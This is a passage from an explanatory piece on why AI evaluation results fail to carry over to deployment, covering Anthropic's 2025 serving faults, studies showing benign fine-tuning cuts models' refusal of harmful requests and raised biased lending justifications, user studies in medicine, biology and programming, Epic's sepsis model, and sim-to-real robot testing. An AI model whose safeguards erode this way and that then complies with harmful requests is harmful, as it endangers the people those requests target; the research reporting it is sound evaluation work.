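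The second was a wrong setting on some servers from 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. It also caused obvious errors in code. Customers of the two cloud services did not have this problem.

The third arose from a mismatch in numerical precision. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the serving software picks from the likely ones. Claude computes these probabilities as 16-bit numbers. On one type of chip, the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the hardware, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes excluded the most likely token from its choices.

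In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround it had added in December 2024. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

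Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final answer may not detect it. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback. The same limit applies to the last column of the table, because a developer that stores a customer's requests may have good reasons not to read them.

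Chance variation in a benchmark score can hide the effect of misrouted requests. As a rough example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the model normally answers 70% correctly, and misrouting a request lowers its chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score drops by 0.16 points, which nobody would notice because the standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.4 points. If 16% are misrouted, the drop is 3.2 points, which is noticeable but could still be mistaken for chance.

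The average also does not show who was affected. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A test on a separate, correctly configured copy would not have detected the routing error. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

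### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Grok's instructions and Claude's serving faults didn't change the models' weights, but fine-tuning does. Companies often fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of their trade. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, for one pass through a set of harmless examples. They compared how often each model refused harmful requests before and after. The table shows the change in average refusal rate across seven test sets, in percentage points.

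| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code cut the smaller Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely changed Qwen3-4B's. Anyone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that training on code was safe.

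Seth and colleagues ran each case once, so small differences in the table mean little. Fraser and colleagues show how much a repeat can vary. They fine-tuned two open models on two general-purpose data sets, five times each, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the order of the examples and other chance details), and then gave each model 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every case, but in the most extreme case the compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. A customer who repeats a supplier's fine-tuning recipe exactly may therefore get a measurably different model.

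Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can make a model refuse less often. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open models on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages, and the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits.

But fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on five harmless data sets and asked them 1,840 safety questions. Training Qwen3-4B on school maths problems cut its share of harmful answers from 27% to 8%. Seth and colleagues had found that training on maths made the same model refuse slightly less often. Both findings can be right, because a model can answer a dangerous question with a warning and general advice, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

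After Qwen3-4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful answers rose to 49%, but much of that was probably measurement error. Models trained this way tended to answer safety questions with a single letter too, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and also found large and often contradictory changes, with models improving on some tests and getting worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that one medical model, UltraMedical, consistently improved while three others declined. The original model's result is therefore a poor guide even to whether safety will improve or decline.

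General tests can also miss the change that matters to a particular customer. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts about unfair lending, however, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Refusals on those prompts fell from 8.3% to zero. Seth and colleagues call this a collapse, which seems too strong because every percentage they give for this test is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, so there may have been only 24 prompts, with refusals falling from two to none. The rise in biased reasons is better evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse, although the starting rate of 66.7% shows that it was already unfit for lending.

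### Ten switches

Suppose the warehouse system has ten settings, each of which is either on or off, and that any of them can be on or off regardless of the others. The number of configurations is

2¹⁰ = 1,024

Repeating the supplier's 3,000 simulated trips for every configuration would take just over 3 million trips. Spreading the original 3,000 across all configurations would give each about three, and three trips without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Real settings are harder to cover than switches because a line of instructions can contain any text. An evaluation report can cover at most a few configurations.

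The distributor can fairly argue that it has only one configuration and needs only that one tested. The Singapore guide uses the same reasoning, which holds until someone changes a setting. Singapore AISI therefore suggests keeping a set of tests to rerun and deciding in advance what should trigger a reassessment. But customers can respond only to changes they know about, and Anthropic's customers had no way to know that a workaround was no longer in place.

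### When settings can be left out

A supplier might object that 1,024 overstates the number of configurations that need testing, because most settings don't affect whether a vehicle gives way, and those that do act separately. If so, testing 11 configurations is enough: the original, and ten others that each change one setting. Adding up the separate effects would then predict the results for the rest.

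Some evidence supports the supplier. Maths training barely changed refusals in any of the four models that Seth and colleagues tested. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, had no discernible effect on the safety of their Mistral models.

But the same temperature change made their Llama models more harmful on average. In Seth and colleagues' table, switching from maths to code lowers the smaller Llama model's score by 59 points but raises Qwen3-4B's by 4. If the effects of the switch and the model were separate, the change would be the same for every model. A supplier therefore can't use evidence from one model to show that a setting is harmless in another. Settings can also interact within a single system. The compiler fault at Anthropic required at least three conditions at once: no workaround, a certain batch size and a certain model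 configuration. Tests that changed one setting at a time could have missed it.

Testing settings in pairs takes only six configurations, which together include every on/off combination of any two of the ten switches. In the first configuration, all ten switches are off. Each switch is then on in three of the other five, with a different set of three for each switch. This is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three from five. Any two of those sets overlap without being identical, so for any two switches, some configuration has both on, and others have each on without the other. But six configurations cannot include all eight on/off combinations of three switches, so these tests could still miss a fault like Anthropic's.

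Each of these configurations also needs enough trips, because finding no difference between two configurations shows little if the test was too small to detect one. Suppose the vehicle fails on 0.1% of trips and a new setting doubles that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the supplier needs about 23,000 trips in each configuration, or roughly a quarter of a million for all 11. A supplier that says a setting does not matter should state how large an effect its test could have missed.

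Engineering can provide stronger evidence than sampling. Suppose the laser scanner cuts power to the motor and applies the brakes whenever someone is within stopping distance, and no software can override it. Then no instruction, memory, fine-tuning or rounding error can cause a collision that the scanner would have prevented. The supplier can support this with a wiring diagram and trials in which the model orders the vehicle to drive at a dummy. The same argument can cover this hazard in all 1,024 configurations, provided that none of the ten switches alters the scanner, the brakes or the speed limit. The scanner will not stop the vehicle from parking in front of a fire exit, so the supplier still has to test the settings for that hazard.

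## How users and working conditions change the outcome

Even if the distributor fixes all ten settings and never changes them, the supplier's result can mislead the safety manager, because the third premise requires the customer's users, tasks and conditions to resemble those in the tests. Researchers have studied how much this matters in medicine, laboratory work and programming, usually by giving people the same tools and observing what they achieve.

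### The same models with and without patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment, run at the University of Oxford. (LLMs are large language models.) The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill at home. Each participant read a scenario, such as a 20-year-old student getting a terrible headache on a night out, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and all agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

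The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants did up to two scenarios each, until every group had given 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the questions directly to the models, 60 times per model per scenario.

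| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

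A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, which is 18 to 32 percentage points less often than when the model was given the whole scenario. The transcripts suggest that this was partly because users often left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

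Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the users put one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those were correct. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

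Medical training does not obviously solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

These results may not hold for real patients, less common conditions or newer models. The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25. A frightened person might describe symptoms more or less carefully than they did. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will also do better.

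### Exam questions and simulated patients

Medical exam scores, which a hospital would probably have checked first to predict these results, were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly beat the human pass mark of 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the success rate among its users was below 20%.

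Simulated users seem like a better substitute for real people because they hold a conversation. The researchers told one model to play the patient, gave it a scenario, and had it consult a second model before answering the same two questions. Across 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients did better than real people on both questions, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

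A simulation that overestimated success by a constant amount would still be useful, since evaluators could subtract the difference. To check for this, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line to the real success rate in each scenario against the simulated one. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 30 points easier for simulated patients was also 30 points easier for real people. For the course of action, the slope was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model, so a 30-point difference in the simulation would correspond to ten points or fewer among real people. For naming conditions, it was between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no useful indication of which scenarios people would find hard. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios and the slopes are imprecise, but even the upper ends of their intervals are well below 1.

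The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. After seeing one such conversation, an evaluator would have learned little from the other nine.

This test covered one way to simulate patients. Someone could write instructions for a more realistic patient who forgets symptoms, asks leading questions and gets distracted. But they would need records of real people using the model to know how often the simulated patient should do each of these things. The warehouse supplier has the same problem with its simulated workers, who write in whole sentences and jump out of the way.

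### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that beat experts at answering biology benchmark questions would help beginners do laboratory work. They focused on skills that have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, an organisation in Massachusetts.

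Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from mid-2025. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That would be a modest benefit, much smaller than one might expect from the benchmarks. These results are for models that are now well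 over a year old.

### Developers who would rather not work without AI

Software developers know their tools better than most people, and they still misjudged how much AI was helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks. The tasks were in large, established projects on which the developers had worked for five years on average. Developers listed each task in advance, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. The outcome was the proportional change in working time:

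*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative *S* means that AI saved time. The table includes the results of a second trial, which METR began in August 2025.

| Estimate | *S* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | |
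| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured in the second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured in the second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In early 2025, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken 48. Earlier experiments had found large time savings on artificial tasks. In one, developers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of their setting that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They did not conclude that AI would slow developers down elsewhere.

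Repeating the trial with different developers could easily have given a different answer. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, it puts the plausible range for a repeat with the same AI at −55% to +193%.

The second trial had 57 developers and over 800 tasks, more than three times as many as the first, but METR trusts it less. METR explained in February 2026 that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long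 each task took.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can make AI appear to save much less time than it does. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, 70 of them take 55 minutes each and the other 30 take ten minutes each. Over all 100, AI cuts the average time by 31%. If the developer is unwilling to do the 30 by hand and leaves them out, the measured saving is 8%.

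METR therefore thinks its new figures probably understate the benefit. It believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Surveying developers is easy but has its own problems. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

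Faster coding does not always produce more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review by colleagues. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the code needed changes. A test of one developer working alone cannot measure this delay, because it depends on how many colleagues are free to review the code.

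### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals had this problem before chatbots were common. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own patients. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, they found 2,552 cases of sepsis among 38,455 hospital stays, and the model missed 67% of them while sending alerts for 18% of patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports an AUC of 63%, against 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. The AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than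 one without, and random guessing would give 50%.

Some of the gap came from how sepsis was defined, not from Michigan's patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. This is a measurement problem, so it belongs to the first premise. Local conditions also seem to matter, since *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 47% to 83% in outside checks of the model.

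In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each customer can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 82% to 92%. The old version, running silently on the same patients, ranged from 65% to 84% and did worse than the new one at every site.

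The new version still produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This share depends on the hospital as well as the model. If a fraction *q* of patients develop sepsis and the alarm goes off for a fraction *f* of the others, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis is

0.6*q* / (0.6*q* + *f*(1 − *q*))

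The model was best at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where *f* was 4%, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But a larger share of its alarms were correct in Oregon, 26% against 20%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct. The AUC does not give the share of alarms that are correct, which a nurse needs to know when deciding whether to trust one.

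Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Deciding what to watch in a workplace

A local study can also measure the wrong thing. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate output from the longer-term effects of people using it. In their view, the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they cannot account for how people interpret and act on a system's output. Their proposals include a preparatory step called context specification, which Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (March 2026) set out in detail in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*.

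The evaluators start by finding out what matters to the people who will buy, use, oversee or be affected by the system. They read policies and incident logs, but informal workarounds and time pressure rarely appear in documents, so they usually have to talk to people too. They then group the concerns and turn each into a construct, a precisely defined property or outcome to measure. For each construct, they describe how the system could plausibly cause the outcome and list what someone could observe if it did. They record all this, along with what is still uncertain, in a document called a Context Brief.

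Holmes and colleagues use the example of a publicly owned railway that wants AI to rank job applicants. Staff ask whether people will rely on the tool too much and lose their skills, and this concern becomes the construct of over-reliance. The suspected mechanism is that busy recruiters trust whoever is at the top of the list. Evaluators could observe how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the AI's summary before the application, neither of which would show up in a test of the ranking alone.

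The process is meant to prevent three errors that could easily happen in the warehouse. The first is crediting or blaming the system for something the workplace caused. If the distributor widens its aisles in the week the vehicles arrive, a fall in near misses may have little to do with the vehicles. The second is relying on a measure that looks rigorous but stops reflecting what it is supposed to measure. Emergency stops per week might seem a good measure of danger, but they also fall if staff become too nervous to use the aisles. The third is basing a decision on a number with no stable relationship to what happens to people. The distributor would make this error if it chose between two suppliers on their simulator scores when nobody had shown that sites with higher-scoring vehicles have fewer injuries.

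A Context Brief also separates what can be tested on a computer from what must be observed on site. The supplier can test at a desk whether the model reads "d3" as a dock or an aisle, but the safety manager has to watch the aisles to learn whether staff still look before stepping out after two months of vehicles that always wait for them.

The method is plausible but so far has little evidence behind it. The railway is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills or up-to-date records that the process needs. A brief also leaves the final measurements undecided.

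### Whether field studies can keep up

Studies of real users are slow. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, but their paper came out in 2026, when the models they tested were long out of date. The four-site study of Epic's new model appeared about four years after the model was released.

The studies also cost money. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, estimates that having engineers do 50 one-hour tasks with each new model would cost about $10,000, and possibly ten times that for experts in a valuable field. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a result should not carry over automatically to a different workflow or group of users. Few customers will have a current study if each one needs a new study for every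 new model.

Benchmarks are faster than realistic tests, but they may not help if they measure something different. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark results. It is still not safe to skip realistic tests, even with newer models.

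Researchers can also design quicker studies. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, the pilot avoided the refusals to work without one that had spoiled the earlier trial. However, METR compared only two models on a single task, so the result provides little evidence about other work or about working without AI.

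Some findings still apply when the model that was tested is replaced. Patients leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter. A new model doesn't change that, but it might compensate by asking better questions. Developers can check this cheaply in each new version with a simulated patient who mentions the important symptom only when asked. Evaluators could then save expensive human studies for cases where a mistake would be serious or people have changed how they use the system. Kalkar and colleagues likewise want the amount of evaluation to depend on the risk in use, with monitoring afterwards.

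This answers the objection for a health service, which can afford a $10,000 or even $100,000 study before giving a chatbot to millions of patients. It is less convincing for a small firm with twelve vehicles, which would need the supplier to pay or other customers to share the cost.

### When people do better than the test

A model can also perform better in real use than a test predicts. Epic's own checks of its new sepsis model gave AUCs between 83% and 86%. The model scored 82% at Michigan, just below that range, but 90% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 92% at MetroHealth. A hospital that had rejected the model because Epic's figures were too low might have missed out on one that worked well on its patients.

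People can also correct a system's mistakes. Bean and colleagues saw some users, none with medical training, steer a conversation away from a model's error. One user seems to have deliberately withheld a piece of information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. In METR's second trial, some developers said they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit the strengths of AI agents, an advantage that a fixed set of tasks would not measure.

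Permanent staff at the warehouse might learn within a week that the vehicle misreads "d3" and start typing "dock 3" instead. A trial with temporary workers on their first day would make the system look more dangerous than it is for most of the year. The safety manager would still need the first-day result, because new temporary workers arrive every December.

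## Why simulation leaves physical behaviour open

The supplier's 3,000 trips took place in a simulator, so the safety manager also has to accept the fourth premise, that machines and surroundings respond in the warehouse as they did in the simulation. A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen if the vehicle took a given action. Somebody has to supply an assumption, or train a model to generate one, for every part of the physical world that affects the result.

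### Once around the control loop

A moving machine works in a control loop, in which it senses, acts, and senses the result. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is approaching a junction and a worker is walking towards the same spot. The laser scanner detects a person 3 metres ahead by timing the reflections of its pulses. The model outputs a command to slow down. The control software turns that command into a braking force, and the vehicle slows by an amount that depends on its brakes, its load and the floor. The worker notices and either waits or walks across. The scanner then takes its next reading with both the vehicle and the worker in new places.

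| Step | What the simulator might assume | What might happen in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Random errors of a centimetre or two | Low winter sun through the dock doors, or mist from the freezers, hides a person completely |
| Model decision | An answer after 0.2 seconds | An answer after 0.6 seconds when the network is busy |
| Actuator movement | New brakes and a friction coefficient of 0.5 | Worn brakes and a damp floor |
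| Changed surroundings | Workers step aside | A worker wearing headphones doesn't |
| Next reading | Follows from the four assumptions above | A scene that the tests never included |

At 2 metres per second, the vehicle travels 0.8 metres during an extra 0.4-second wait for the model, which is twice its braking distance on the simulated floor.

An error at one step also changes what the machine senses at the next. On the damp floor, the vehicle stops 0.4 metres beyond where it stopped in the simulator. The scanner and the model are working as they did in the tests, but from this position the end of a rack hides the side aisle, so the next reading contains no person and the model sends the vehicle forward.

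Delay can make an error grow by itself. Suppose the steering software measures how far the vehicle is from the middle of the aisle and, in every cycle, steers to remove the whole of that offset. If *e*ₙ is the offset in cycle *n*, and the software acts on a reading that is *d* cycles old, then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *e*ₙ₋*d*

With no delay, a vehicle knocked 10 centimetres off course returns to the middle one cycle later. With a delay of one cycle, it overshoots and keeps swinging 10 centimetres to either side. With a delay of two cycles, the swings widen, and after ten cycles the vehicle is 40 centimetres off course. A simulator that left out the delay would show the vehicle returning to the middle in all three cases.

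However, feedback often reduces the effect of such errors. A vehicle that slows less than expected can detect this and brake harder, so a simulator with slightly wrong friction may still predict the right stopping place. It is hard to tell from inspecting a simulator whether an error will grow or shrink, so researchers compare simulated runs with real ones.

### Ranking, failure rates and rare situations

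A simulator can rank robots well and still get their failure rates wrong or leave out the rare situations in which serious injuries happen. A developer choosing between two versions of a robot needs the ranking to be correct. A safety manager deciding whether to allow either one near staff needs accurate failure rates, and anyone worried about serious injury needs the simulator to include those rare situations.

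Most of the evidence is about whether simulators rank robot policies correctly. A policy is the trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers run the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot, then usually report the Pearson correlation *r* between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Halving every simulated success rate would leave *r* unchanged, so a high *r* is not evidence that the simulated rates match the real ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that *r* can also be unstable when the policies succeed about equally often, and that it does not directly measure ranking.

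A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), does look at ranking. For each policy *i*, researchers find every policy *j* that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to *i*, and take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. They then average over all *n* policies:

MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|

where *R* is the real success rate, the maximum covers only wrongly ordered pairs, and a policy with no such pair counts as zero. The measure dates from SIMPLER, a 2024 project that tuned simulated scenes to match real robot experiments.

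### Robots tested in simulation and on hardware

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a simulator that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team built from Veo 2, a video-generation model. After further training on robot recordings, the model takes the current view from the robot's four cameras and the arm positions the policy has chosen, and generates the next frames. The policy responds to those frames, and the cycle repeats. The video model has learned from footage how objects tend to move, so nobody enters a friction coefficient.

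The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. Across all its experiments, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than they achieved on real robots.

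The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. For the best policy, the simulator predicted which changes would harm performance most, with an *r* of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. That correlation is imprecise because it is based on only four points. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to nearly 1, and a fifth point would not be enough to exclude zero.

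The video simulator has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects. In one run, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Warehouse collisions also involve contact, so the simulator may get them wrong too. An eight-second simulation is also too short to show a floor getting wetter during a shift.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports 1,800 real trials of robot policies trained on many tasks at once. Researchers ran each real task 50 times per policy and condition, and most simulated tasks 200 times. The study mainly compared ways of training, but it also tested three familiar tasks both in simulation and in reality under normal conditions. At two of the three, every policy did better in reality, although the researchers had expected more success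 in simulation, where less is uncertain.

One of the two tasks where simulated and real success rates clearly differed was turning a mug the right way up. The simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, while in the real trials a person decided when to stop. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. The problem was in the scoring, and the simulated physics may have been fine. The researchers had not yet explained the difference on the other task, putting a kiwi in the centre of a table. With 50 real trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so they could easily have missed smaller differences between simulation and reality.

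In a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, one policy left the robot in its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed the conditions. A test that counted only collisions would have scored those 89 runs as safe.

*SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system that automatically builds simulated scenes, shows the clearest separation between ranking and failure rates. The table covers three policies on two tasks.

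| Task | Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | π0 | 100% | 34% |
| Stacking dishes | π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| Stacking dishes | GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Putting away a marker pen | π0 | 48% | 4% |
| Putting away a marker pen | π0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Putting away a marker pen | GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

The MMRV is zero for both tasks, the best possible score, and *r* is 0.88 and 0.92. Yet the simulated success rate for π0 at stacking dishes is 66 points too low. A buyer who relied on that figure would have rejected a policy that succeeded in every real trial. The simulator also scored π0.5 as 30 points better than π0, although the two did equally well in reality. This error doesn't affect the MMRV, which weights each ranking error by the difference in real success rates, here zero.

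Simulators do not all err in the same direction, so a buyer cannot apply a standard correction. *DREAM* (2026) reports simulated success 7 to 14 points below real success, except in one case where they matched. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation, which is the more dangerous error. That comparison used starting positions from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the match may be worse for other positions. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports simulated success rates close to the real ones, with a correlation (*r*) of 0.91 across three tasks.

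Some of the highest correlations come from simulators that generate video. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a close match with a real-world ranking of eight policies, using only 100 hours of compute on an H100 chip. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI in the physical world, puts the correlation at 0.989. In *RoboWorld*, the policy chose each action after receiving the simulator's latest image, as in a real control loop.

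*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an *r* of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. The simulator received the first image of a session and the policy's sequence of actions, and predicted the rest. Because the policy did not have to react to the simulator's mistakes, the result is weaker evidence about errors that compound when the policy and simulator respond to each other.

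### Combining simulated and real trials

Developers can correct a biased simulator by running some of the same trials on hardware. Suppose they run *n* trials in both settings and a very large number in simulation alone. They can use the paired trials to estimate the simulator's error and subtract it. With the best weighting, the variance of the corrected success rate is

*σ*²(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*

where *σ*² is the variance of a single real trial and *ρ* is the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same trial. If *ρ* is 0.9, 50 real trials are worth about 263. If *ρ* is 0.3, they are worth about 55, so the simulator has contributed almost nothing. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a comparison in which adding simulated runs gave no extra precision when the correlation was low.

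This *ρ* differs from the *r* in the robot studies, which compares average success rates across policies. A simulator could correctly predict that a policy fails 20% of the time but be wrong about which trials it fails. Its *r* might then be close to 1 even if its *ρ* is close to zero.

A simulator can also become less informative as developers use it. If they keep whichever version of their system scores best, they will sometimes select one that exploits an error in the simulator. According to *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn better simulated scores into better real performance. The paper uses many automatically generated scenes to make this overfitting harder.

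### How many miles without a death

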